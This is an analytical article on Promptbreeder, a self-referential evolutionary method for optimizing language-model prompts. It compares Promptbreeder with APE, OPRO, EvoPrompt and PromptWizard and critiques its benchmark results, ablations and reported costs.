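# How Promptbreeder was received, and its influence on automated prompt optimization

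## What Promptbreeder does, and how APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt differ

Promptbreeder is a method for automatically improving the instructions given to a large language model. It keeps a population of instructions, tests them on questions with known answers, and replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger. The language model writes these copies, and the requests that tell it how to alter the instructions evolve too. Promptbreeder presents this second layer of evolution as its main novelty.

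*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) appeared as a preprint in September 2023. Its five authors, Chrisantha Fernando, Dylan Banarse, Henryk Michalewski, Simon Osindero and Tim Rocktäschel, all worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A fuller version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added running times and further baselines (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2024).

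### Why wording mattered

In 2022 and 2023, a few words added to a question could decide whether a model solved it. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) recounts the best-known case. Adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of OpenAI's InstructGPT from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems.

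The effect of a prompt's wording was hard to predict. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported that Google's PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together". A prompt combining the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", scored only 49.4%.

Automatic prompt optimization replaces the guessing with a search by algorithm. Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, write its goal roughly as follows:

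ρ* = argmax over ρ of E[ f( M(ρ + x) ) ]

Here M is the model, x a question from a set with known answers, ρ the prompt given with it, and f the score of the resulting answer, often simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong. E is the average over questions, and ρ* the prompt with the highest average. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, never change, so the search also works on a model that its owner offers only through a paid interface. There are too many possible prompts to test them all, so the methods in this field propose candidates, score them and keep the better ones. Such methods were still needed after the models of 2023, since Ramnath and colleagues found in 2025 that models were still unpredictably sensitive to the phrasing, order and formatting of prompts.

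### The algorithm

Promptbreeder optimizes the task-prompt, the instruction that accompanies a question. A mutation-prompt tells the model how to rewrite a task-prompt. Each unit of the population holds two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model receives the question with the first task-prompt and writes out its working, then receives the second task-prompt after that working and gives the final answer. Fernando and colleagues took this two-stage method from Plan-and-Solve, an earlier hand-written prompting method. When the prompt includes exemplars (worked examples), the unit also holds two or three correct workings-out.

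A run goes like this:

1. The user writes a short description of the problem and supplies training questions with answers.
2. The model writes the starting task-prompts. For each one, the program joins the description to a mutation-prompt and a thinking style, both drawn at random, and takes the model's continuation. Thinking styles are general hints about solving problems. The authors wrote 39 of them by hand, along with 56 mutation-prompts.
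3. The program picks two units and measures the fitness of each: the share of 100 randomly chosen training questions that the model answers correctly with that unit's prompts.
4. The fitter unit survives, and a mutated copy of it overwrites the loser. This is a binary tournament.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, typically for 20 to 30 generations with a population of 50. In each generation the program pairs off the whole population.
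6. The fittest unit of the entire run goes on to the test questions.

Two formulas describe the mutation in step 4:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

M′ = LLM(H + M)

P is the parent task-prompt, M is the mutation-prompt, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. LLM(…) is the text the language model writes next, so P′ is the new task-prompt. H is a hyper-mutation prompt, an instruction for rewriting mutation-prompts, and M′ is the new mutation-prompt.

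Promptbreeder's self-reference has limits. H is a single hand-written line, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", which the system never rewrites. A mutation-prompt has no fitness of its own and survives only if the task-prompts in its unit keep winning. The fitness measure is also fixed, and Fernando and colleagues concede that the system finds new ways to make mutants but not to judge them.

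Fitness scores are also noisy, because each measurement uses a fresh batch of only 100 questions. If one unit would answer 60% of all training questions correctly and its opponent 65%, binomial arithmetic gives the weaker unit a little under a one in four chance of winning a tournament between them. The authors accepted this noise because they thought a small fixed set of questions, though it would give steadier scores, carried a higher risk of producing prompts that fail on new questions.

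A mutation operator makes a new candidate from existing ones, and Promptbreeder's operators fall into five classes. In direct mutation, Promptbreeder either applies the mutation-prompt to one parent or, without using a parent, prompts the model for "A list of 100 hints" about the problem and keeps the first. In estimation-of-distribution mutation, it gives the model a list of prompts to continue, taken either from the current population or from past champions in a unit's ancestry.

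Hyper-mutation generates a new mutation-prompt, either using H or from the problem description and a random thinking style, and immediately applies it to the task-prompt. Lamarckian mutation, named after the old theory that organisms pass on traits acquired during life, gives the model a working-out that led to a correct answer and has it generate an instruction that could have produced that working-out. The last class, crossover and context shuffling, copies a task-prompt from another unit or swaps some of the exemplars.

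The operator count will confuse anyone rebuilding the system, because Fernando and colleagues report nine equally likely operators but describe ten named procedures. Crossover and exemplar resampling also have separate 10% chances of being applied.

### One prompt's path through a run

The example below combines wording from different parts of the paper's two versions. The scores and one of the rewritten prompts are invented.

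Promptbreeder's problem description for GSM8K is "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". For one unit, the program draws the thinking style "Let's think step by step" and a mutation-prompt that begins "As a really good teacher, explain the instruction" and specifies a child as the audience. It joins these to the description, which it places between the labels INSTRUCTION and INSTRUCTION MUTANT, and gives the text to the model to fill in the missing mutant. The model might return a prompt that begins "Solve the math word problem by breaking the problem into smaller, more manageable parts", which is one of the starting prompts printed in the paper for GSM8K. A second draw produces the unit's other task-prompt, and the unit keeps the teacher mutation-prompt.

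In its first tournament, the unit competes against one whose task-prompt is "Draw a diagram representing the problem", another of the printed starting prompts. If the first unit gets 62 of its 100 questions right and the second gets 48, a copy of the first replaces the second.

If the program now picks first-order mutation, the simplest operator, it puts the teacher instruction before the copy's task-prompt and adds the same two labels. The model might return "Read the story, do one small sum at a time, and write down the number". The copy enters the population with this new task-prompt, P′.

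If the program picks first-order hyper-mutation instead, it changes the teacher instruction first. The model receives H followed by the teacher instruction and writes a replacement. A run on GSM8K produced the mutation-prompt "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child", which looks like a descendant of the teacher instruction. The program immediately applies the replacement to the task-prompt, so the next tournament indirectly tests whether the replacement improves prompts.

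### The three rivals

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) came almost a year before Promptbreeder and does much less searching. Zhou and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Waterloo, gave a model a prompt that began "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs", showed a handful of inputs with their correct outputs, and had the model complete the sentence "The instruction was". By default, they sampled 50 guesses at the instruction. APE scores every guess on a small random subset of the training data, drops the poor ones, tests the promising ones on more questions and returns the best. Promptbreeder's Lamarckian operator reuses both the idea of inferring an instruction from examples and the story of the friend.

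Zhou and colleagues also tried an iterative variant, in which the model rewrites the leading candidates each round. The pool as a whole improved, but the top instruction tended to stay the same. They observed "diminishing returns to further selection rounds", and quality seemed to settle after three rounds. They therefore left iteration out of the default method, though they noted that it helped slightly on tasks where APE did worse than human prompt writers.

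OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) appeared in September 2023, the same month as Promptbreeder and also from Google DeepMind. Yang and colleagues give the model one long meta-prompt containing the 20 best instructions so far (with their scores, from worst to best), three random examples from the training set, and a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. At each step the model writes eight new instructions, a scoring model tests them, and the best join the list. OPRO has no parents, tournaments or crossover. On GSM8K, the scores come from a fixed 3.5% of the training questions, or about 260.

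The record of earlier attempts matters. When Yang and colleagues had the model write 50 instructions in a single step without that record, none beat the starting phrase "Let's solve the problem". The step-by-step search found a far better instruction within six steps.

Unlike Promptbreeder, OPRO includes each prompt's score in the list it shows the model. Yang and colleagues found that showing the scores led to better proposals, whereas Fernando and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that their model could not use the fitness values and merely copied entries. Both teams noticed that entries near the end of a list influence a model's output more, so OPRO places the best prompts last. One of Promptbreeder's operators does the same but tells the model, falsely, that the order is descending, because otherwise the new prompt was too similar to the last entry.

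EvoPrompt, also from September 2023, came mainly from Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research and is the method most similar to Promptbreeder. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turns two standard evolutionary algorithms into written instructions for a language model. In the genetic version, a prompt's chance of being chosen as a parent is proportional to its score. The model combines two parents into one prompt and then mutates it. Each round adds ten new prompts to the existing ten and keeps the best ten.

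The other version imitates differential evolution, a method for lists of numbers that builds a new candidate y = a + F(b − c), where a, b and c are existing candidates and F is a scaling factor. To apply this to prompts, the model finds where two random prompts differ, mutates only those parts, combines them with the best prompt so far, and crosses the result with the prompt being considered for replacement. The new prompt replaces that one only if it scores higher. In both versions, the model's instructions stay the same throughout.

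| Method | What generates candidates | What stays fixed | What evolves | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | A model that guesses the instruction behind sample answers | The guessing template | Nothing by default; the pool of prompts in the iterative variant | Inputs with correct outputs |
| OPRO | A model that receives scored past prompts and three exemplars | The directions in the meta-prompt; the scoring questions | The list of scored prompts | Questions with answers; a starting prompt, which may be empty |
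| EvoPrompt | A model that follows written crossover and mutation steps | Those steps; the scoring questions | A population of ten prompts | Questions with answers; some hand-written prompts |
| Promptbreeder | A model under one of several mutation operators | The hyper-mutation prompt; the set of operators; the fitness measure | Task-prompts, mutation-prompts and, where used, exemplars | Questions with answers; a problem description |

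The last column needs a qualification. Fernando and colleagues say that Promptbreeder starts from a single problem description, whereas EvoPrompt starts from a whole population of hand-designed prompts made for the task. But Guo and colleagues mixed hand-written prompts with model-generated ones in EvoPrompt, and they used one general starting population for a suite of hard reasoning tasks. Promptbreeder also relies on human input, since its 95 hints and mutation-prompts are hand-written, though they are generic, so a new user doesn't have to write them again.

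### The two claimed differences

Fernando and colleagues argue that Promptbreeder is novel for two reasons. The first is that its mutation-prompts evolve. APE's iterative variant uses a single rewording request, EvoPrompt a fixed set of steps and OPRO a fixed set of directions, whereas Promptbreeder starts with dozens of ways to rewrite a prompt and generates more as it runs. This describes the four designs accurately, but the contrast with OPRO is weaker than it sounds, because most of what guides the model's next proposal in OPRO is a list of scored prompts that changes at every step.

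Promptbreeder is also designed to keep its prompts diverse, because Fernando and colleagues attributed APE's plateau to a loss of variety among the candidates. Before showing the model a list of prompts, the program removes near-duplicates using BERT, a small language model that turns text into numerical vectors for comparison. If a run gets stuck, Promptbreeder can put random characters in front of a prompt, lower the fitness of prompts that resemble many others, or let the randomness of the model's writing evolve along with the prompts.

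The diagnosis is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not offer it when they reported the plateau, and their experiment allows another explanation. They asked the model to vary an instruction "while keeping the semantic meaning", which confines the search to paraphrases however many rounds it runs. OPRO drops that restriction. It lacks Promptbreeder's special mechanisms for diversity and only takes several random samples per step and asks the model for something different. In one GSM8K run by Yang and colleagues, OPRO was still finding better prompts at step 107.

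## What the authors' own experiments show

Promptbreeder's main result is a score of 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, which Fernando and colleagues compared with 80.2% for OPRO and 77.9% for APE. PaLM 2-L dates from 2023, and newer models are much better at grade-school arithmetic, so these figures are now useful only as evidence about prompt-search methods.

The scores are zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no examples. The authors tested Promptbreeder on seven other benchmarks. MultiArith, SingleEq, AddSub and SVAMP contain short arithmetic word problems. AQuA-RAT has multiple-choice algebra problems, CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and StrategyQA has yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The table gives the main results from the ICML version, as percentages of test questions that PaLM 2-L answered correctly.

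| Benchmark | Promptbreeder | 2,000 starting prompts, no evolution | Plain problem description | APE's phrase | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.9 | 65.5 | 60.1 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| AQuA-RAT | 62.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 | 45.7 | 37.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.4 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 67.3 | 71.9 |
| StrategyQA | 71.8 | 70.1 | 15.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| SVAMP | 90.2 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 86.7 |
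| AddSub | 87.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| SingleEq | 96.4 | 96.1 | 94.7 | 82.2 | 92.0 |
| MultiArith | 99.7 | 99.4 | 84.0 | 95.8 | 99.3 |

### The comparison with other methods

APE searches for a new instruction for each task, but Fernando and colleagues used one phrase on all eight benchmarks, so the APE column does not measure APE as a method. Zhou and colleagues had already published the phrase, which begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and which APE had produced for MultiArith and GSM8K. Promptbreeder ran a separate search on each benchmark's own training questions. On the six benchmarks other than MultiArith and GSM8K, the table therefore compares a prompt tuned for the benchmark with one that was not. The hand-written phrases were not tuned for any of the eight.

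OPRO has a score on GSM8K only. EvoPrompt is missing from the table altogether, although the authors discuss it as concurrent work.

Even the GSM8K comparison is shaky. Yang and colleagues, who developed OPRO, got 71.8% from PaLM 2-L with "Let's think step by step", while Fernando and colleagues got 66.5% with the same phrase, model and benchmark. Differences in test set-up therefore account for about five points, more than Promptbreeder's 3.7-point lead over OPRO. OPRO's 80.2% is Yang and colleagues' published figure, and it is unclear whether the Promptbreeder team reran OPRO's winning prompt in their own set-up.

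A second comparison with APE, this time using prompts with exemplars, covers 24 small language tasks, such as finding a rhyme or making a word plural. The main text of the ICML version states that Promptbreeder outperformed APE on 21 of the 24 tasks, but the appendix states only that it matched or outperformed APE on 21. The scores show 10 wins, 11 ties and 3 losses for Promptbreeder. Five of the wins are by one or two points, and some others are large, such as 100% against 61% on rhymes. Two of the losses are also large, with Promptbreeder scoring 7% against APE's 70% on rewriting sentences formally and 0% against 32% on naming what several things have in common.

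The two methods also ran on different models in that comparison. APE used text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, while Promptbreeder used a version of PaLM 2-L without such training. To separate the effect of the method from that of the model, the authors put APE's starting procedure and rewording request into their own system and ran it on PaLM 2-L. Full Promptbreeder beat this hybrid on 21 tasks. But the hybrid scored 1% on giving the first letter of a word, which seems to reflect answers in the wrong format more than a weak search.

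Promptbreeder was compared with a simpler baseline on ETHOS, a collection of online comments for testing hate-speech detection. The baseline was the one-line prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech", which was also the problem description that Promptbreeder started from. It reached 80% accuracy, and the pair of prompts that Promptbreeder evolved reached 89%. The evolved pair runs to several paragraphs, with a definition of hate speech, a list of signs to look for and advice about satire. The gain is substantial, but a person asked to write a careful prompt would probably have included much of this too, and the authors did not test such a prompt.

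### Evolution against no evolution

The main table in the 2023 preprint had no control for evolution itself. Fernando and colleagues added two controls to the ICML version. For one, they generated 2,000 starting prompts in the usual way and then stopped. A full run makes 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations, so this control had a similar budget. For the other, they used the problem description as both task-prompts. (The discussion describes this second control differently, as a Promptbreeder run started from the description, but the very low StrategyQA score fits the unevolved version in the table's caption better.)

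Evolution added 18.4 points to the first control on GSM8K. On the other seven benchmarks it added between 0.3 and 4.3.

The plain description was sometimes the stronger control. Promptbreeder tied with it on AddSub and beat it by only 0.1 points on CommonsenseQA. Promptbreeder's lead was 23.8 points on GSM8K and 55.9 on StrategyQA, but the StrategyQA figure is misleading. Random guessing on yes/no questions scores about 50%, so the description's 15.9% almost certainly means that the model often failed to give a usable "yes" or "no". Much of the StrategyQA gain probably came from putting answers in the right form.

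The authors defend the small gains by pointing out that several baselines were already high. They note that going from 99.4% to 99.7% on MultiArith halves the error rate, which they equate to a gain of 17.25 points on GSM8K. But MultiArith has 600 problems and the authors tested on half of them, so the 0.3-point gain corresponds to one question.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

The standard error of an accuracy score, the typical size of its random error, is

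√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the true accuracy and n the number of questions. For a prompt that is right 80% of the time, a 100-question fitness score has a standard error of 4 points, so scores anywhere from 72% to 88% would be unremarkable.

That matters a great deal when a search picks the highest of many scores. If all 2,000 starting prompts had a true accuracy of 65%, the luckiest would still score about 80% on its 100 questions. Test scores aren't inflated in this way, because the test questions played no part in the choice, but the search may still have picked a lucky prompt over a better one. If the authors chose the winner of the control without evolution on a single 100-question score, some of the 18.4-point gap may come from poor selection among the 2,000 prompts. During evolution, by contrast, a surviving unit is scored on new questions in every generation. A fairer control would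 have retested the most promising starting prompts on more questions, as APE does.

Test sets are larger, but some are not large enough to settle the smaller gaps. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which gives the difference between two scores a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 18.4-point gain from evolution is far outside that range, and the 3.7-point lead over OPRO is about two and a half standard errors, before allowing for the differences in set-up. Elsewhere the picture is weaker:

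- On AddSub, with about 198 test questions, evolution's gain of 2.0 points has a standard error of 3.4.
- On AQuA-RAT, with 254, the gain of 4.3 points has a standard error of 4.3.
- On SVAMP, with 500, the gain of 3.2 points has a standard error of 2.0.

These estimates treat the two scores as independent. Comparing the prompts question by question could give a more precise answer, but the paper does not include the data for that. Evolution beat the 2,000 starting prompts on all eight benchmarks, which would happen about once in 256 tries if the two approaches were equally good. So evolution probably helps in general, though only a little outside GSM8K. These calculations do not account for luck in the search itself, because the table gives one score per benchmark and does not show how much repeated runs vary.

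### Self-reference or a good start?

The controls test evolution as a whole and do not isolate the effect of evolving the mutation-prompts. To test that effect, Fernando and colleagues ran four ablations, experiments that each remove one part of a system and measure how much performance drops. The first replaced hyper-mutation with ordinary mutation, and the second replaced the Lamarckian operator in the same way. The third started every unit from the plain problem description instead of varied prompts, and the fourth gave every unit the same initial mutation-prompt.

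Each run had a population of 10 and lasted 200 evaluations. The table shows the change in the population's mean training fitness, in percentage points, averaged over the whole run. A negative number means the removal lowered fitness. The paper labels one row "CS_STRATEGY_QA", which by elimination should be CommonsenseQA.

| Benchmark | No hyper-mutation | No Lamarckian operator | No varied starting prompts | No varied starting mutation-prompts |
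|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.1 | −4.7 | −13.0 | +4.8 |
| AQuA-RAT | −0.8 | −3.0 | −6.5 | +0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | −1.7 | −2.3 | −13.7 | −2.4 |
| StrategyQA | −16.4 | −7.1 | −11.2 | −12.1 |
| SVAMP | −1.1 | −2.0 | −7.3 | −2.5 |
| AddSub | −0.1 | −0.3 | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| SingleEq | +1.8 | −1.2 | −5.5 | 0.0 |
| MultiArith | −4.4 | −8.1 | −9.9 | +2.1 |

The authors conclude that removing any self-referential operator does harm "under nearly all circumstances", and that the varied starting prompts contribute most. A sceptic can read the same results as evidence that the hand-written hints account for most of the improvement. Removing the varied starting prompts lowered scores on every benchmark, by 2.4 to 13.7 points. Removing hyper-mutation lowered scores by less than 5 points on six benchmarks and raised the score on SingleEq. StrategyQA is the only benchmark where removing hyper-mutation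 did more harm than any other removal. Without StrategyQA, the average loss from removing it is about 1.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance without repeated runs.

But the design of the ablations favours the starting prompts. A version that starts with worse prompts has low fitness early on, which lowers its average even if it later catches up completely. Hyper-mutation can only help after it has produced better mutation-prompts and those have produced better task-prompts, and these runs left little time for that. Twenty generations of five tournaments make about 100 mutations, of which two in nine, or roughly 22, would be hyper-mutations.

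As further evidence for self-reference, the authors report how often each operator produced a mutant fitter than its parent during a GSM8K run. Zero-order hyper-mutation, which writes a new mutation-prompt from the problem description and a thinking style, had the highest rate, at 42%. The rate was 23% for first-order hyper-mutation, which rewrites the existing mutation-prompt, and 12% for direct mutation. The Lamarckian operator had the lowest rate, at 6.3%.

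These rates can't be compared directly with the ablation results. A success rate counts improvements but not their size, and an operator that rarely succeeds may still produce the occasional prompt that takes over the population. The Lamarckian operator seems to do this, because removing it hurt performance on GSM8K slightly more than removing both kinds of hyper-mutation, despite its 6.3% success rate. Other operators can also make up for a missing one, so removing an operator with a high success rate may have little effect on performance.

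Noise also makes the 42% less impressive. An operator that returned the parent unchanged would still beat the parent's winning score between a third and a half of the time, because the copy would be scored on a new batch of questions. The rate would be about a third if the parent had narrowly beaten an equally good opponent, and nearly half if the opponent had been far worse. A rate of 42% is therefore compatible with changes that are mostly harmless. Direct mutation's 12% suggests that most of its changes made prompts worse, so zero-order hyper-mutation still looks much better.

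That operator is also hard to count as self-improvement, because it ignores the mutation-prompt that has evolved so far and draws again on the hand-written thinking styles, as the starting procedure does. Its success is evidence for those hints at least as much as for self-reference. First-order hyper-mutation is the better test, and its 23% against 12% is the paper's most direct support for the idea that rewriting mutation-prompts helps.

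The list of the most successful mutation-prompts from a GSM8K run is less encouraging, because four of the six closely follow prompts the authors supplied. The top entry, "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", had a 24% success rate and is their hyper-mutation prompt with a change of spelling. The third is the teacher instruction from their starting list, almost word for word, and two more are versions of the hand-written "A list of 100 hints". The two with new wording had success rates of 17.8% and 10%. This also fits the ablation in which GSM8K fitness rose by 4.8 points when every unit started with the hyper-mutation prompt as its mutation-prompt.

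The paper does not compare test scores from repeated full-sized runs with and without hyper-mutation, which would be necessary to settle the question.

### The winning prompts

The paper's introduction gives an evolved GSM8K prompt that reads like a teacher's marking guide, with advice about notation, full sentences and neat working. But the prompt that scored 83.9% was just the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. Fernando and colleagues call it "unintuitively simple" and take it as more evidence that models are sensitive to wording. One plausible explanation is that PaLM 2-L, which had not been trained to follow instructions, was continuing a text, and textbooks usually put the word "solution" before a worked answer.

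Some of the other winning prompts are stranger. One of the two AddSub prompts is "You know what's cool? A million dollars." The first SVAMP prompt is "visualise solve number". The first prompt in the winning CommonsenseQA pair is the unchanged problem description, which calls the questions math word problems, apparently by mistake. The SingleEq prompt, however, sensibly tells the model to isolate the essential facts and set up equations.

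When Promptbreeder could also evolve exemplars, scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks and fell from 83.9% to 83.5% on GSM8K. The authors observe that the exemplars then dominate and the task-prompts "drift into nonsense". The pair evolved for AddSub was "The mutant" and "mutant". These results are better evidence for choosing good exemplars than for evolving instructions. The hand-written exemplars used as a baseline did surprisingly badly on PaLM 2-L, scoring 65.7% on MultiArith, where "Let's think step by step" alone scored 99.3%. They still beat Promptbreeder on CommonsenseQA, by 87.4% to 85.9%.

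A limit on the length of the model's answers may explain some of these oddities. According to the appendix, the model could write at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a new prompt, 30 for its working and 5 for its final answer. Thirty tokens is a sentence or two, which would cut off most step-by-step solutions to GSM8K problems and favour prompts that lead to brief working. The limit can't have applied exactly as stated, because some GSM8K solutions printed in the paper are much longer, but one AddSub solution does break off in the middle of a sum. The authors don't specify the limits for the baseline prompts. If those were equally low, the comparison was unfair to phrases that ask for long reasoning.

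### A different model and a wrong description

Promptbreeder also worked on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fernando and colleagues report GSM8K test scores of 65.5% and 63.9%, against 52.5% and 53% for "Let's think step by step". These gains of 11 to 13 points are well beyond sampling error and show that the method does not depend on PaLM 2-L. The baselines are again a little suspicious. A longer Plan-and-Solve prompt got only 44.7% on one of these models, although its developers had reported 59.3% with the older text-davinci-003.

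Both sets of winning prompts contain text left over from the mutation-prompts. One tells the model to answer "without using any words from the original instructions", a requirement the authors had written for the model that rewrites prompts. The other includes advice about "taking breaks as needed" and tells the model to give the final answer "as 71".

The last test replaced the GSM8K problem description with a bad one. Starting from "Write some text", the best prompts improved from 57.5% to 66.6% over 2,500 evaluations. Starting from "Write a poem", they improved from 33.8% to 57.7%. Both results were well below the 83.9% reached from an accurate description. The authors call the Lamarckian operator "critical when the problem description is absent, insufficient, or misleading", but here it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The prompts that scored 66.6% were "frstpart" and "few it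 eomt", and they did about as well as "Let's think step by step", which scored 66.5% in the same paper.

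## Tests by other researchers, and the dispute over cost

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative outside test of Promptbreeder in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* and found that a much simpler method did about as well on less than half the search budget. They worked at Google Cloud AI Research, a different part of Google from the Promptbreeder team.

Their method first uses APE to search for a good instruction, then searches for good exemplars to go with it. The exemplars are questions that the model already answered correctly during the first search, so collecting them takes no extra work. The second search starts from random sets of exemplars, keeps the best set, and makes new versions of it by swapping one exemplar at a time.

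Promptbreeder ran with a population of 40 for 10 generations. Both methods used a public version of PaLM 2 on four tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that were difficult for earlier models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the validation questions, which guided the search, and on the test questions.

| Task | Two-stage search, validation | Promptbreeder, validation | Two-stage search, test | Promptbreeder, test |
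|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a film | 94.0 | 94.0 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 86.0 | 84.0 | 79.0 | 74.5 |
| Counting objects | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| Making a name funny by changing one character | 86.0 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 87.0 |

Promptbreeder made 240 passes through the validation questions, compared with 100 for the two-stage search. Wan and colleagues describe Promptbreeder's budget as 2.5 times as large, though by their own counts it was 2.4 times.

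The two methods tie on accuracy, so the case against Promptbreeder here is about cost. Their average test scores are 87.5% and 87.1%, and each task had only 200 test questions. Promptbreeder's five-point win on funny names has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and its 4.5-point loss on arithmetic has one of about 4.2.

### Exemplars or instructions?

Wan and colleagues infer that choosing exemplars well can matter more than an elaborate search for instructions. They argue that the main difference between their method and Promptbreeder is that theirs optimizes exemplars, while Promptbreeder changes them at random. But Promptbreeder also selects exemplars to some extent, since a unit with helpful exemplars wins more tournaments. The two methods also search for instructions differently, so comparing them on four tasks can't isolate the effect of the exemplars.

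Their main experiment is better evidence. It covered 26 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and allowed each search 32 passes through the validation questions. With "Let's think step by step" and no exemplars, PaLM 2 averaged 60.3%. The best instruction optimizer, ProTeGi, raised the average to 68.1% by having a model criticize a prompt's mistakes and then rewrite the prompt. Keeping the original phrase and searching for three exemplars instead raised it to 72.9%. Optimizing both the instruction and the exemplars took twice as many passes and raised it to 77.3%.

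Some of the optimized "instructions" also contained examples. The paper prints winning prompts for three of the four tasks in the Promptbreeder comparison, and their test scores match Promptbreeder's exactly, so they are probably its prompts. The film prompt is a list of watched films followed by recommendations. The arithmetic prompt is a worked solution to the equation 2(x + 3) − 5 = 15, with no instruction. If these are Promptbreeder's prompts, its search for instructions produced something close to an exemplar.

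### The comparison with PromptWizard

PromptWizard is a rival optimizer from Microsoft Research India. Like Promptbreeder, it uses thinking styles to produce varied instructions. It then has the model criticize the best instruction and use the criticism to rewrite it. The model does the same for a set of examples, some of which it generates itself.

*PromptWizard* (Agarwal, Magazine and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimizers on 19 small language tasks, using GPT-3.5 Turbo without exemplars. The accuracy column below shows the unweighted average of each optimizer's 19 task scores. The call counts also come from the paper, which gives none for APE in this comparison.

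| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Reported model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| APE | 47.5 | – |
| InstructZero | 54.5 | 1,730 |
| EvoPrompt | 58.3 | 5,000 |
| Promptbreeder | 58.5 | 18,600 |
| Instinct | 60.7 | 1,730 |
| PromptWizard | 67.0 | 69 |

Unlike the others, InstructZero and Instinct adjust numerical inputs to a small open model, which then writes instructions for the larger one.

PromptWizard beat Promptbreeder on 11 tasks, lost on four and tied on four. Some of its advantage probably comes from answer formats. On a task that involves judging how similar two sentences are, Promptbreeder scored 1% and PromptWizard 29%. PromptWizard's prompt for that task lists all six permitted answers, such as "4 - Almost perfectly", and a model without the list would rarely produce the right wording. Learning the format is a legitimate part of optimizing a prompt, but it is weak evidence of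 which method finds better ways to reason.

The same table also compares Promptbreeder with EvoPrompt, which the Promptbreeder paper does not do. EvoPrompt scored higher on ten tasks and Promptbreeder on five, but their averages were almost identical. Promptbreeder's evolving mutation-prompts therefore brought no visible benefit over EvoPrompt's fixed ones, although the two systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of self-reference. Promptbreeder beat APE by an average of 11 points, with both methods using the same model.

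PromptWizard's own ablations are consistent with what Wan and colleagues found about exemplars. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the step that generates and scores varied instructions, accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 95.4% to 95.2%, but it fell to 45.9% when they removed the written reasoning from the exemplars.

### What a run costs

Fernando and colleagues report that a typical run read about 301 million tokens, generated 6 million and took an estimated 12 hours. This was for 50 units, 20 generations and batches of 100 questions. They don't give the number of model calls, but it follows from the design. Each generation makes 50 fitness evaluations, and each question needs two calls because a unit has two task-prompts:

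50 evaluations × 20 generations × 100 questions × 2 calls = 200,000 calls

Writing the mutants adds little, since there are only about 25 per generation.

The estimate fits the other figures reasonably well. It implies about 1,500 input tokens and 30 output tokens per call. That is a lot of input for a short arithmetic question, so the token count may come from runs with exemplars or long prompts. The researchers typically ran 8 to 16 models at once, which would make each call take two to four seconds.

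The GPT-3.5 experiments had a budget of USD 300, or about USD 200 at the prices when the authors prepared the ICML version. They concede that this is "not extremely cheap" but consider it moderate.

The figure of 18,600 calls is far too low for a full run. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to the Promptbreeder paper and describe it as an estimate, but don't show how they reached it. At 200 calls per evaluation, 18,600 calls would cover 93 evaluations, which is less than two generations. Even the short ablation runs in the Promptbreeder paper, with 200 evaluations each, would need about 40,000 calls. The figure also doesn't match the number of evaluations in a full run (1,000) or the number of mutants (about 500). It might describe a run with much smaller batches, but that is a guess.

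The critics then assume 80 tokens per call and arrive at USD 2.90 per task. The Promptbreeder paper reported about 200 times as many tokens and a budget 70 to 100 times as large, so the critics have understated Promptbreeder's cost, at least at its published size. This also casts some doubt on the accuracy comparison, because Promptbreeder ran on less than a tenth of its usual budget if it had only 18,600 calls in their test.

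PromptWizard's count of 69 applies to the small language tasks. On arithmetic tasks it made 129 calls. (One caption in the paper assigns the 69 to BIG-Bench Hard, but the text and Microsoft's *PromptWizard* announcement both assign it to the language tasks.) The 69 break down as follows:

- 48 calls to refine the instruction, in three rounds of 16
- 5 to select exemplars
- 12 to refine the instruction and exemplars together
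- 4 to write out reasoning, check it, and add a statement of the task and an expert persona

PromptWizard's calls are not equivalent to Promptbreeder's, because it apparently puts several questions into one call. In each refinement round, it scores nine new instructions on batches of five questions, which would take 45 calls if it asked the questions one at a time. Tokens are a fairer measure. By the paper's own figures, Promptbreeder uses 270 times as many calls as PromptWizard but only 60 times as many tokens. With the token count that Promptbreeder's authors reported, it uses about 12,000 times as many tokens.

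### Does the cost matter?

Fernando and colleagues reply that a user pays for the search once and benefits every time they use the prompt. This is a good argument if the prompt serves many questions. A cost of USD 200 spread over a million questions is 0.02 cents per question, and even a small gain in accuracy could be worth that. For someone with a thousand questions, it is 20 cents per question, which is hard to justify.

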